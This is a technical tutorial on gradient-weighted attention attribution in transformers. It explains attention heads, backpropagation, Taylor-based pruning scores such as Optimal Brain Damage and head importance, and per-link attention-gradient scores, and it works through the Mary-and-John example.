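# Gradient-weighted attention: tracing which input tokens drive a transformer's next-token predictions

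## Attention, loss and gradients: the background

Gradient-weighted attention estimates which parts of a prompt led a language model to its prediction of the next word. It applies to transformers, the neural network architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. A transformer contains many attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Each head puts a weight on every position it reads from. The technique multiplies each weight by a gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's error is to that weight. The product, called the attention-gradient score, estimates how much the error would change if that connection were removed.

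### From prompt to prediction

A decoder-only transformer, the kind of model that chatbots run on, takes text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses, for example, the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The prompt has 14 tokens, and the sensible continuation is "Mary".

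The model first looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. In GPT-2 small, the embedding is a list of 768 numbers, and the model adds a second vector to it that encodes the token's position. Each position then has its own running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the initial vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

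Each layer consists of a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer one, typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length, and adds it to the stream. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) points out that attention is the only mechanism in a transformer that mixes information between tokens, so any effect of "Mary" on the prediction after the final "to" must pass through at least one attention head. A causal mask stops each position from receiving information from positions to its right, because in training the model predicts the next token at every position at once and could otherwise use the tokens it is supposed to predict.

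After the last layer, one more matrix (the unembedding) converts the vector at the final position into a number for each token in the vocabulary, that token's logit $z_w$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss grades those probabilities against one token $w^*$, which in training is the token that really came next:

$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}, \qquad L = -\ln p_{w^*}$$

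The loss is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 100%. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the correct name an average probability of 49% over 100,000 prompts of the Mary-and-John type. For a prompt where the probability is exactly 49%, the loss is −ln 0.49, or about 0.71.

An attribution method explains a single number, called the target. The target can be the loss or the logit of a particular token, though a lone logit has no absolute scale, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Wang and colleagues used the difference between the logits of the two names, which averaged 3.56 in favor of the correct one, or odds of about 35 to 1. A logit difference isolates the choice between Mary and John from everything else the model has to get right, such as predicting a name at all. The target also affects how to read the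 signs, because a helpful token raises the correct logit but lowers the loss.

### One attention head, step by step

Write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector at position $i$ as a head receives it, after the layer normalization that rescales it to a standard size. The head has four learned matrices of its own, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. It computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ for the position that does the reading and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ for every position it could read from. In GPT-2 small these are short vectors of 64 numbers. Their dot product, divided by the square root of their length, is the attention score before softmax, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

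$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Every weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights for one reading position sum to 1. The causal mask stops the sum at $i$, so in a matrix with one row per reading position, every entry above the diagonal is zero.

The weights settle where the head reads. To get what it reads, the head computes a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ at each position, averages the value vectors using the attention weights, and multiplies the average by $W_O$, which expands it from 64 numbers back to 768. All the steps after the softmax are multiplications and sums, so they collapse into one formula for the head's output at position $i$:

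$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$$

Each term of the sum is one attention link, through which position $i$ reads from position $j$ in this head. The heads of a layer run in parallel, and each adds its output to the residual stream.

The notation follows Elhage and colleagues, who stress that the choice of source position is separable from the information that moves. As a thought experiment, they suggest running the model once to record its attention weights, then again with those weights frozen. In a model without MLPs, and ignoring layer normalization, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. Most of the complexity in attention is in how the weights are computed.

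Newer models use variants of this attention mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions grouped-query attention in Llama 3, where several heads share keys and values, and multi-head latent attention in DeepSeek-V3, which stores keys and values in compressed form. Both still end in a weighted sum of value vectors, so the formula also applies to them.

In the formula, $A_{ij}$ is only one factor in what a link contributes. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, split a link's share of the attention output into the attention weight, the length of $W_O W_V x_j$ relative to that output, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A link with a large weight adds almost nothing if its vector is very short, and it cancels part of what other links add if its vector points the opposite way from the output. They also deleted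 value vectors in four open models, following several rankings of token importance, and measured how much the models' predictions worsened. Of these rankings, attention weight alone was the worst at predicting which deletions would harm the predictions.

Large attention weights often fall on very short vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found this in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. Its separator tokens receive heavy attention but have short vectors. In decoder-only models, the token with a large weight and a short vector is usually the first one in the prompt, which researchers call an attention sink. Barbero and colleagues report that almost 80% of the attention in a typical Llama 405B prompt goes to this token. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that its value vector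 is between a third and a tenth of the typical length for the same head. One head in Gemma 7B suggests that the sink lets a head change almost nothing by default. This head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends mostly to the first token, whose value vector is the shortest of all.

### Gradients and the backward pass

The derivative of the loss with respect to a number inside the model is the rate at which the loss changes when that number changes slightly and the model recomputes everything that depends on it. The gradient with respect to a vector is the list of these derivatives, one per entry. Multiplying a derivative by a change in the corresponding number gives a first-order estimate of the resulting change in the loss.

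The gradient estimates the effect of small changes on the loss well, but it can be far off for large ones. For example, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit is $p_{w^*} - 1$, which is −0.51 when the token's probability is 0.49. The gradient therefore predicts that raising the logit by 0.1 will lower the loss by about 0.051, and the actual drop is 0.050. For an increase of 3, it predicts a drop of 1.53, which is impossible because the loss starts at 0.71 and can't go below zero. The actual drop is 0.66.

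Backpropagation computes all the slopes together, which avoids nudging each internal number in turn and rerunning the model. The forward pass produces the prediction and stores the intermediate results. The backward pass starts from the loss and works back through the layers to the embeddings, multiplying by the derivative of each step, following the chain rule. Along the way it computes a gradient for every quantity in between, including MLP activations, value vectors and attention weights. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and on a 14-token prompt each head has 105 links, for a total of 15,120. One backward pass gives the slopes for all of them, whereas cutting each link separately would take 15,120 more runs.

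### Ablation, patching and gradient × input

Ablation means removing or blanking a component, link or token, rerunning the model and measuring how much the target changes. Researchers differ in what they put in the gap. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied each head's output by a switch and set the switch to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeros, perhaps because later layers rely on a head's average output as a constant, so they used the average over similar sentences. For input tokens, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" placeholder and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. The course notes in Bau Lab's *Week 7* recommend token ablation as the ground truth for checking other attribution methods, with the caution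 that a text with gaps is an unnatural input. Ablation can also understate what a component does, because the rest of the model may compensate. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that normally copy the name into the output, other heads took over the job.

In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on a second prompt, saves an internal activation, inserts it at the same place in the run on the first prompt and measures the change in the output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a single MLP output that flips a prediction from "Italy" to "France" when it is moved from one run to the other. Because the model itself produced the inserted value, the network stays closer to its normal operation than it does when the activation is set to zero. The choice of second prompt determines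 what the test isolates. Wang and colleagues kept the sentence templates but put in three random names, so the patch preserved the grammar and destroyed the information about which name repeats. Such pairs take work to design, and the results hold only relative to the pair. As with ablation, every component needs its own run.

Gradient × input swaps the experiment for an estimate. For a token with embedding $e_j$ and a target $T$, it is the dot product

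$$e_j \cdot \frac{\partial T}{\partial e_j}$$

The gradient alone measures how strongly the target responds to a slight shift of the embedding. Its dot product with the embedding is a first-order estimate of what the embedding contributes compared with a vector of zeros. A single backward pass is enough to compute this signed number for every token in the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues note that the method suffers from saturation. Where the model's response has flattened out, the gradient is close to zero even if the token mattered a great deal. The all-zero embedding is also an odd baseline, since it corresponds to no actual token.

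### The attribution problem

Explaining a predicted token involves finding which earlier tokens mattered and by what route they affected the output. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) defines token attribution as one score per input position for a single prediction. The scores are signed if the method separates tokens that pushed the prediction up from those that pushed it down. Gradient × input and token ablation both produce such scores, but they combine the effects of every path from a token to the output. Barez and colleagues regard this as a general limit of input attribution, which identifies influential inputs without showing how the model uses them. They add that the same methods also work on internal representations, where they can begin to trace how information moves from layer to layer.

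Wang and colleagues traced the route for the Mary-and-John prompt through 26 heads of GPT-2 small. Heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name is a repeat. Further heads carry this signal to the final position, where it alters the queries of a few late heads, the Name Movers. The Name Movers then attend less to "John" and mostly to "Mary", and copy the name they attend to into the output. Both names affect the prediction, but a list of token scores would not show that "Mary" supplies the answer while the second "John" helps determine where the late heads attend.

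Raw attention weights do not show which input tokens drive a prediction either. A weight $A_{ij}$ measures how much a head reads from position $j$, but not what it reads or whether the output uses it. For example, two other late heads in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues call Negative Name Movers, also attend to the names in the prompt but lower the logit of whichever name they attend to.

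## Estimating importance from the change in loss

The attention-gradient score uses the same arithmetic as a family of pruning methods. Pruning deletes parts of a trained neural network to make it smaller and faster, which requires knowing which parts matter least. Researchers have long tried to predict this from derivatives instead of ablating each part in turn. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023) traces research on pruning back to 1988, almost three decades before the transformer.

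### The Taylor expansion

Let $a$ be a single number inside the network, such as a weight or the output of a neuron. Write $g$ for the first derivative of the loss with respect to $a$ at its current value, and $h$ for the second derivative. If $a$ changes by $\delta$, the Taylor expansion of the loss is

$$L(a+\delta) = L(a) + g\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}h\,\delta^2 + \dots$$

Removing the component sets $a$ to zero, which is a change of $\delta = -a$. The change in loss is therefore

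$$\Delta L = L(0) - L(a) \approx -g\,a + \tfrac{1}{2}h\,a^2$$

The first term follows the tangent line from the current value down to zero. The second term corrects for curvature, since the slope usually changes along the way.

Suppose $a = 2$, $g = 0.3$ and $h = 0.1$. The first-order estimate is −0.3 × 2 = −0.6, so removing the component should lower the loss by 0.6. Curvature adds ½ × 0.1 × 2² = 0.2, which gives a second-order estimate of −0.4. The first-order estimate overestimates the drop because it uses the starting slope of 0.3 for the whole step. The slope falls to 0.1 as the component reaches zero, so it averages 0.2, and the loss changes by 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4. The second-order estimate is exact if all higher derivatives are zero.

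Many papers drop the minus sign and report $g\,a$. A positive score then means that the component currently raises the loss.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) gives the expansion for replacing a component with any constant $c$, not just zero, where the change is $\delta = c - a$. With the same numbers and $c = 1$, the second-order estimate is −0.3 + 0.05 = −0.25. Mean ablation uses the same formula, with $c$ set to the component's average over many inputs.

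### Optimal Brain Damage: keeping the second-order term

*Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) applied the expansion to a network that read handwritten zip code digits. The goal was to delete the weights whose removal would raise the average training loss the least. A weight has the same value for every training example, so the average of its first-order term is the weight times the average gradient. Training stops near a minimum of the average loss, where the average gradient is close to zero, so the first-order term is negligible.

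The second-order terms form a large matrix, the Hessian, with an entry for every pair of weights. For a network of about 2,600 parameters, that is roughly 6.5 million entries. Le Cun and colleagues kept only the diagonal, which ignores any interaction between weights, and also ignored everything beyond second order. Each weight $w_k$ then gets the score

$$s_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\,h_{kk}\,w_k^2$$

At a minimum of the loss, no $h_{kk}$ is negative, so according to this score, deleting a weight can only raise the loss or leave it unchanged. A small weight can still have a high score if the loss curves sharply as that weight changes. Le Cun and colleagues computed the diagonal with a backward pass that takes about as much computation as the one for ordinary gradients. Deleting the weights with the lowest $s_k$ first raised the loss far less than deleting the smallest weights first.

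The sum of the scores matched the actual increase in loss for up to about 800 deleted parameters, or 30% of the network. Beyond that, the two diverged. Le Cun and colleagues attributed this partly to the ignored interactions between parameters and partly to higher-order terms, which matter more as larger weights are deleted. With retraining, the network could lose about 60% of its parameters with almost no drop in performance. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, included the interactions by using the full Hessian, and reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights.

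### Molchanov's criterion: the size of the first-order term

In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) pruned feature maps in image classifiers, using the first-order term that Optimal Brain Damage had dropped. A feature map is the grid of numbers that one learned filter produces when it scans an image. Its values and their gradients differ from image to image, so $g\,a$ is rarely zero for a particular image, even if it averages to zero over the training set.

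Consider two components and two images. For one component, $g\,a$ is +0.6 on one image and −0.6 on the other. For the other component, the values are +0.01 and −0.01. Both averages are zero, yet the loss depends far more on the component with the larger values. Taking the absolute value for each example before averaging recovers the difference:

$$\Theta = \mathbb{E}_x\,\big|\,g(x)\,a(x)\,\big|$$

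The scores are now 0.6 and 0.01. If $g\,a$ follows a normal distribution around zero, $\Theta$ is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so the criterion measures the spread of the first-order effects.

Optimal Brain Damage estimates the rise in average loss, which depends on curvature once training has converged because the first-order effects on individual examples cancel. Molchanov's criterion uses the absolute first-order term, which measures how strongly the loss on a typical example responds to the component, in either direction. This term does not estimate the change in average loss, so its use for pruning is justified by evidence that it ranks components well. It also needs no second derivatives. In Molchanov and colleagues' implementation, scoring with Optimal Brain Damage took 30 times as long, though they noted that a better implementation could make it only 50% slower.

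To test the rankings, they removed each of the 4,224 feature maps in VGG-16, an image network they had adapted to recognize 200 bird species, and recorded the size of the change in loss. Within layers, the first-order criterion had an average rank correlation of 0.73 with these measurements, against 0.59 for Optimal Brain Damage. Across the whole network, however, its correlation was only 0.14, because raw scores were higher in early layers, which made comparisons between layers unreliable. Dividing each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer raised the network-wide correlation to 0.73. On AlexNet, an older network trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, Optimal Brain Damage did better, with a correlation of 0.72 across layers against 0.55 for the normalized first-order criterion.

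Molchanov and colleagues also compared two ways of ranking feature maps by the measured change in loss. One used the signed change, so the first maps deleted were those whose individual removal lowered the loss the most. The other ignored the sign and started with the maps whose removal changed the loss the least. Surprisingly, ignoring the sign preserved accuracy better. They attribute this to deletions with large effects, which destabilize the network as they accumulate, even if each looks beneficial alone.

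The signed first-order term can be informative at other stages of training. Before training, for example, there is no reason to expect the average gradient to be zero. Cheng and colleagues describe SNIP, a 2019 method that scores each weight of an untrained network by the absolute value of gradient times weight.

### The head importance score

Michel and colleagues carried Molchanov's criterion over to attention heads. The switch that multiplies the head's output $\text{Att}_h(x)$ is a mask variable $\xi_h$, equal to 1 in normal operation and 0 when the head is off. Increasing $\xi_h$ slightly moves the head's contribution along the direction of $\text{Att}_h(x)$, so by the chain rule, at $\xi_h = 1$,

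$$\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h} = \text{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\, \text{Att}_h(x)}$$

Turning the head off is a step of −1 in $\xi_h$, so the first-order estimate of the change in loss is minus this derivative. It is the same $-g\,a$ as before, with a vector in place of a single number. The head importance score averages its absolute value over many inputs:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,\text{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\, \text{Att}_h(x)}\,\right|$$

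The dot product sums over every position in the text and every entry of the vector. Each head in GPT-2 small outputs 768 numbers per position, so for a 14-token prompt the dot product sums 10,752 products. Because the head's output is a sum over attention links, the dot product also splits into one term per link, and each term is that link's attention-gradient score.

Michel and colleagues found that taking the absolute value was crucial, because large positive and negative contributions from different examples otherwise cancel. In a fully trained model, they would cancel almost completely. Scaling $\xi_h$ has the same effect as scaling the head's output matrix $W_O$, and at a minimum no small change to $W_O$ alters the average loss. The signed average would therefore be close to zero for every head, including the important ones.

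The scores were normalized within each layer, following Molchanov and colleagues. One forward and one backward pass over the data give the scores for all heads at once, so computing them is no slower than training on the same data.

They tested the idea on a transformer that translates English into French and on BERT, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They first removed heads one at a time. The full translation model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Its encoder, which reads the English sentence, has 96 self-attention heads. Only eight of them changed the score significantly when removed, and four of those removals improved it. The largest drop was 0.53 points.

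Michel and colleagues then deleted heads in steps of 10%, starting with those that had the lowest $I_h$. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% without noticeable damage, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. On some other tasks BERT could lose more, up to 60% for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Deleting half of BERT's heads made it up to 17.5% faster on large batches.

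Ranking heads by $I_h$ worked better than ranking them by the measured effect of removing each one alone, even though $I_h$ is only an approximation. A likely reason, which Molchanov and colleagues gave for feature maps, is that a signed ranking starts with the heads whose removal raised the score, and some of those have large effects.

### Why scores for single heads mislead

A score computed one head at a time assumes that every other head stays in place. For two components, the expansion has an extra term:

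$$\Delta L_{12} \approx \Delta L_1 + \Delta L_2 + h_{12}\,a_1 a_2$$

Here $\Delta L_1$ and $\Delta L_2$ are the effects of removing each component alone, and $h_{12}$ measures how the gradient for one component changes with the other. For example, the loss ½(2 − $a_1$ − $a_2$)² is zero when both components equal 1, and removing either one raises it to 0.5. Adding the two effects predicts a loss of 1 with both removed, but the actual loss is 2, and the cross term accounts for the difference. The first-order estimate is even worse, because both gradients are zero and it predicts no change.

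The translation model behaved similarly. For 88 of the 96 encoder heads, removing that head alone made no significant difference, but when Michel and colleagues removed 80% of the encoder's heads together, BLEU fell to around 30. The remaining heads could compensate for the removed ones only while enough of them were left. The number of cross terms also grows with the square of the number of deletions. Removing 10 heads involves 45 pairs, and removing 100 involves 4,950.

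Interactions can also make a sum of individual effects too large. A list with one score per head can't show these interactions, but *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measures them between heads in the Mary-and-John circuit. In this circuit, early heads detect the repeated name, and S-Inhibition heads carry that signal to the final position. In all 36 pairs with one head of each type, removing either head reduced the other's effect. This makes sense for heads that work in series, since removing one already disrupts part of the signal that removing the other would disrupt. The paper also reports that the two Negative Name Movers lost half their effect after a single S-Inhibition head was removed.

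### Recomputing the scores

An obvious response is to remove one component, compute new gradients for the smaller network and then choose the next component to remove. Molchanov and colleagues did this in 2016, retraining the network briefly after removing each feature map. The new gradients reflect the earlier removals, but each choice is still based only on the estimated effect of the next removal.

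Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, apply the procedure to attention heads without retraining in between. They showed that removing one BERT head changes the gradients in other layers too, so the original scores go out of date. Their score is the product of the sizes of the gradients for the head's query, key and value matrices. Unlike $I_h$, it doesn't multiply any gradient by the quantity it belongs to. With about 20% of its heads left, BERT's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of financial texts fell from 96.82% to 90.08%. Three related models lost between 1.4 and 8.8 percentage points at the pruning levels Guo and Sheridan chose for them.

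The comparison doesn't show how much of this comes from recomputing the score. Guo and Sheridan tested their method against random pruning and a fixed ranking by attention entropy, but not against $I_h$ or a fixed version of their own score. The procedure also needs a new pass over the data for every deleted head, or 144 passes to rank all of BERT's heads.

Asiaee's experiments better isolate the effect of recomputing scores, although they concern the units of a small image classifier. In blocks of 32 units, the ratio that measures how much of the Hessian lies off the diagonal averaged 0.849, so a score based only on the diagonal leaves out much of the Hessian. Asiaee pruned half of the 256 units in one layer, then swapped internal values between inputs and checked how often the pruned and original networks still predicted the same class. Agreement rose modestly, from 58.4% with scores computed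 once to 61.4% with recomputed scores.

### Adding attention entropy

In *Entropy Meets Importance*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) argue that $I_h$ also misses how a head distributes its attention. The score depends on the head's output and its gradient, so a head that focuses on one decisive word can score the same as one that spreads its attention over the whole sentence. They examined BERT in the range where pruning by $I_h$ makes accuracy collapse. For a misclassified review, some of the deleted heads had attended strongly to the words carrying the sentiment, while some of the surviving heads attended to uninformative ones.

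Their remedy is to combine $I_h$ with the entropy of the attention weights, $E_h = -\sum_j A_{ij} \ln A_{ij}$, averaged over reading positions. Entropy is zero when a head attends to a single token and highest when it attends to all tokens equally. After rescaling both quantities to run from 0 to 1, they compute

$$\text{HIES}_h = \alpha\,\hat{I}_h + (1-\alpha)(1-\hat{E}_h)$$

and delete the heads with the lowest values. The formula protects heads that concentrate their attention.

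The unpruned BERT averaged 86.80 over eight language tasks. Pruning 10% of the heads lowered the average to 86.50 when the heads were chosen by the combined score and 86.42 when they were chosen by $I_h$. The gap widened with more pruning, to 85.20 against 84.47 at 30% and 81.43 against 79.50 at 50%. Removing the most concentrated heads first gave 66.44 at 50%, lower than the 69.82 for random removal, which supports the idea that concentrated heads matter.

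The headline figures are much larger, with up to 15.2% better quality and 2.04 times the stability (how often the pruned model agrees with the original). Both come from CoLA, a task about whether sentences are grammatical, at 50% pruning. Without CoLA, the average advantage at 50% pruning shrinks from 1.9 points to 0.9. Choi and colleagues also tuned $\alpha$ separately for each task and pruning level, while $I_h$ has no $\alpha$ to tune. On LLaMA-2-7B, they report up to 10.5% higher average accuracy than with $I_h$.

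### First-order scores on newer models

Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) tested a close relative of $I_h$ on five models in *Magnitude Profile Pruning*. This score combines the absolute values of gradient times weight for every weight in a head. They compared it with their own method, which keeps heads with unusually large weights and needs no data, and with several others, including a version of SparseGPT that uses the diagonal of a Hessian. They measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss, so lower is better. None of the models was retrained after pruning.

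| Model and share of heads removed | Gradient × weight | Weight size only | SparseGPT version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, 12.5% | 11.1 | 20.4 | 142.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, 25% | 17.7 | 41.4 | 344.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, 50% | 47.9 | 7,227 | 1,870 |
| RoBERTa-large, 12.5% | 7.79 | 7.27 | 7.90 |
| RoBERTa-large, 25% | 81.8 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| RoBERTa-large, 50% | 13,485 | 45.8 | 42.2 |

The first-order score was clearly the best on LLaMA-3-8B, but by far the worst of the three on RoBERTa-large once more than 12.5% of the heads were removed. On Mistral-7B, perplexity was 93.6 with 12.5% of the heads removed but only 13.3 with 25% removed. Since the method ranks the heads once, the larger set should contain the smaller one, so removing the additional heads apparently reversed most of the increase in perplexity. Adding up positive scores for individual heads could not predict this. Dewage and colleagues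 used 32 text samples for the gradients and a single random seed, so part of the variation may be noise.

Importance scores also depend on the data used to compute them. Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* that a network at a minimum of the loss on clean data is generally not at a minimum on noisy data, so the first-order term doesn't vanish there. They prove that pruning widens the gap between noisy and clean loss if it moves the weights in a direction that raises the noisy loss and the noisy loss has greater curvature than the clean loss. A pruned model can therefore keep its accuracy on a clean test while its confidence becomes less reliable. They recommend fine-tuning a model after pruning it with first-order scores.

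Computers are now fast enough in some cases to measure the change in loss directly instead of estimating it. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026), Sheth, Lin and colleagues switch off each head of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B in turn and measure the change in loss on a few hundred reasoning problems. They use the results to decide which individual weights to delete. With 20% of the weights deleted, Llama-3-8B correctly answered 70.8% of the science questions in the ARC-Challenge test, compared with 43.9% when the weights were chosen by Wanda, a method based on the sizes of weights and activations. With the same share deleted, it scored 65.4% on grade-school math problems, below Wanda's 72.1%. Sheth and colleagues didn't compare their measurements with gradient scores. Their method avoids the error of the Taylor approximation, but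 it still misses interactions between heads because it tests them one at a time.

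## Scoring a single attention link

A head importance score can show that a head matters, but not which tokens it reads from. The same first-order estimate also works one level down, for a single attention link. The number $a$ in the Taylor expansion is then the attention weight $A_{ij}$, and its product with the gradient is the link's attention-gradient score:

$$S_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

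Cutting the link sets $A_{ij}$ to zero, so the estimated change in loss is $-S_{ij}$. A negative score means that the link lowers the loss, which helps the prediction, and a positive score means that it raises the loss. If the target is the correct token's logit instead of the loss, a positive score means that the link helps.

### What the gradient measures

Write $u_j = W_O W_V x_j$ for the vector that the head carries from position $j$. The head's output at position $i$ is the sum of $A_{ij}\,u_j$ over all the positions it reads from. If $A_{ij}$ rises by a small amount $\delta$ while the other weights stay the same, this output shifts by $\delta\,u_j$. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output at position $i$. The loss then changes by $\delta\,g_i \cdot u_j$, so

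$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}} = g_i \cdot W_O W_V x_j$$

The vector $g_i$ is the direction in which an addition to the residual stream at position $i$ would raise the loss fastest, taking into account the effects of all later layers. Its dot product with the vector carried from $j$ is positive if the two point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposing directions. The score therefore estimates how much the information carried from $j$ raised or lowered the loss.

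The dot product also splits the score into four factors:

$$S_{ij} = A_{ij}\;\lVert u_j\rVert\;\lVert g_i\rVert\;\cos\theta_{ij}$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between $u_j$ and $g_i$. The link adds a vector to the stream whose length is the weight times the length of $u_j$. Attention sinks usually score low because their vectors are short. All heads in a layer add to the same stream, so they share the same $g_i$ at each position. The scores of two links into that position can therefore differ only because of their weights, the lengths of the vectors they carry, and the angles between those vectors and $g_i$.

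A link's score reflects what the link carried, but not why the head attended there. In the Mary-and-John circuit, the Name Movers' links to "Mary" carry the name, while the S-Inhibition heads influence where the Name Movers attend. The scores of the S-Inhibition heads' own links include this influence, because the gradient at those heads' output includes the output's effect on the Name Movers' queries.

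### Adding up the links of a head

The signed scores of all links in a head sum to the quantity inside the absolute value in the head importance score of Michel and colleagues:

$$\sum_i \sum_{j \le i} S_{ij} = \sum_i g_i \cdot \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,W_O W_V x_j = \sum_i g_i \cdot \text{head}(x)_i = \text{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\,\text{Att}_h(x)}$$

Since $g_i$ doesn't depend on $j$, the first step moves it outside the inner sum, leaving the head's output at position $i$. The last step joins the outputs at all positions into one vector, $\text{Att}_h(x)$. The result equals $\partial L/\partial \xi_h$, the derivative of $L$ with respect to the head's on-off switch. This identity between derivatives is exact, although each score only approximates the effect of an ablation.

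$I_h$ takes the absolute value after summing the link scores in each example, so links within the same example can still cancel. If a head's only nonzero link scores in an example are +0.5 and −0.5, that example adds nothing to $I_h$. A head with low importance can therefore contain links with large scores.

### A worked example

Suppose a head at the end of the Mary-and-John prompt attends to only three tokens, and the target is the loss on "Mary". The weights and gradients in the first two rows are invented, and the other rows are calculated from them.

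| | "When" | "Mary" | "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient with respect to the weight | 0 | −2 | +1 |
| Attention-gradient score | 0 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Change in loss from cutting the link | 0 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Change in loss from cutting the link and rescaling the other weights | −0.75 | +0.643 | −0.167 |
| Gradient with respect to the attention score before softmax | +0.30 | −0.45 | +0.15 |

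"When" receives 60% of the attention, but its score is zero because the vector it supplies has no first-order effect on the loss. *Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case in BERT, where the separator token received heavy attention but scored low on a related attribution measure.

The link to "Mary" has half the weight of the link to "When" but by far the largest score in magnitude. Cutting it removes $0.3\,u_{\text{Mary}}$ from the head's output, which raises the loss by an estimated 0.6. The three scores sum to −0.5, so removing the head's entire output at this position would raise the loss by about 0.5.

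### Rescaling the other weights

After the cut, the two remaining weights sum to 0.7, whereas softmax weights always sum to 1. If the experimenter instead blocks the link before softmax, by setting its attention score to minus infinity, softmax divides the remaining weights by 0.7. The weight on "When" rises from 0.6 to 0.857, which doesn't affect the loss because its gradient is zero. The weight on "John" rises from 0.1 to 0.143, which adds 0.043 to the loss and brings the total increase to 0.643.

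To write this in general form, let $G_{ij}$ stand for $\partial L/\partial A_{ij}$ and let $\bar G_i = \sum_m A_{im} G_{im}$ be the average gradient in the row, weighted by attention. In the example, $\bar G_i$ is −0.5. The estimated change in loss is

$$\Delta L \approx -\frac{A_{ij}\,(G_{ij} - \bar G_i)}{1 - A_{ij}}$$

Subtracting $\bar G_i$ accounts for the attention that moves to other tokens, and dividing by $1 - A_{ij}$ accounts for the rescaling. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) derive the corresponding formula for blocking any set of links in one row. Their method, *WISH*, finds the image regions behind each word that a vision-language model writes.

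The correction can change the scores substantially. Blocking "When" lowers the loss by 0.75, the largest effect of the three, although its plain score is zero. The head's weight on "Mary" rises from 0.3 to 0.75 after "When" is blocked. A token that contributes nothing itself can therefore still affect the loss by taking attention away from a useful one.

The last row of the table measures a small change instead of a removal. Raising the attention score $s_{ij}$ slightly increases $A_{ij}$ and reduces all the other weights in proportion to their size. By the chain rule,

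$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = \sum_m G_{im}\,A_{im}\,(\mathbb{1}_{m=j} - A_{ij}) = A_{ij}\,(G_{ij} - \bar G_i)$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{m=j}$ is 1 for the link itself and 0 for the others. For "Mary" this gives 0.3 × (−2 + 0.5) = −0.45. The three gradients sum to zero, since adding the same constant to every attention score leaves the softmax unchanged.

This gradient is the numerator of the formula for a rescaled cut, without the division by $1 - A_{ij}$. Dividing 0.45 by 0.7 gives 0.643 again. The difference is small for a weak link and very large for a dominant one. With a weight of 0.99, the gradient before softmax is a hundredth of the estimated effect of blocking the link, because softmax is nearly saturated and a small change in the score hardly changes the weights.

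The appropriate estimate depends on the intervention it is meant to predict. The plain score matches setting some attention weights to zero and leaving the others unchanged. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes this intervention in its tests of how models learn from examples in the prompt. The rescaled score matches the attention knockout that Wahba and colleagues use, which acts before softmax.

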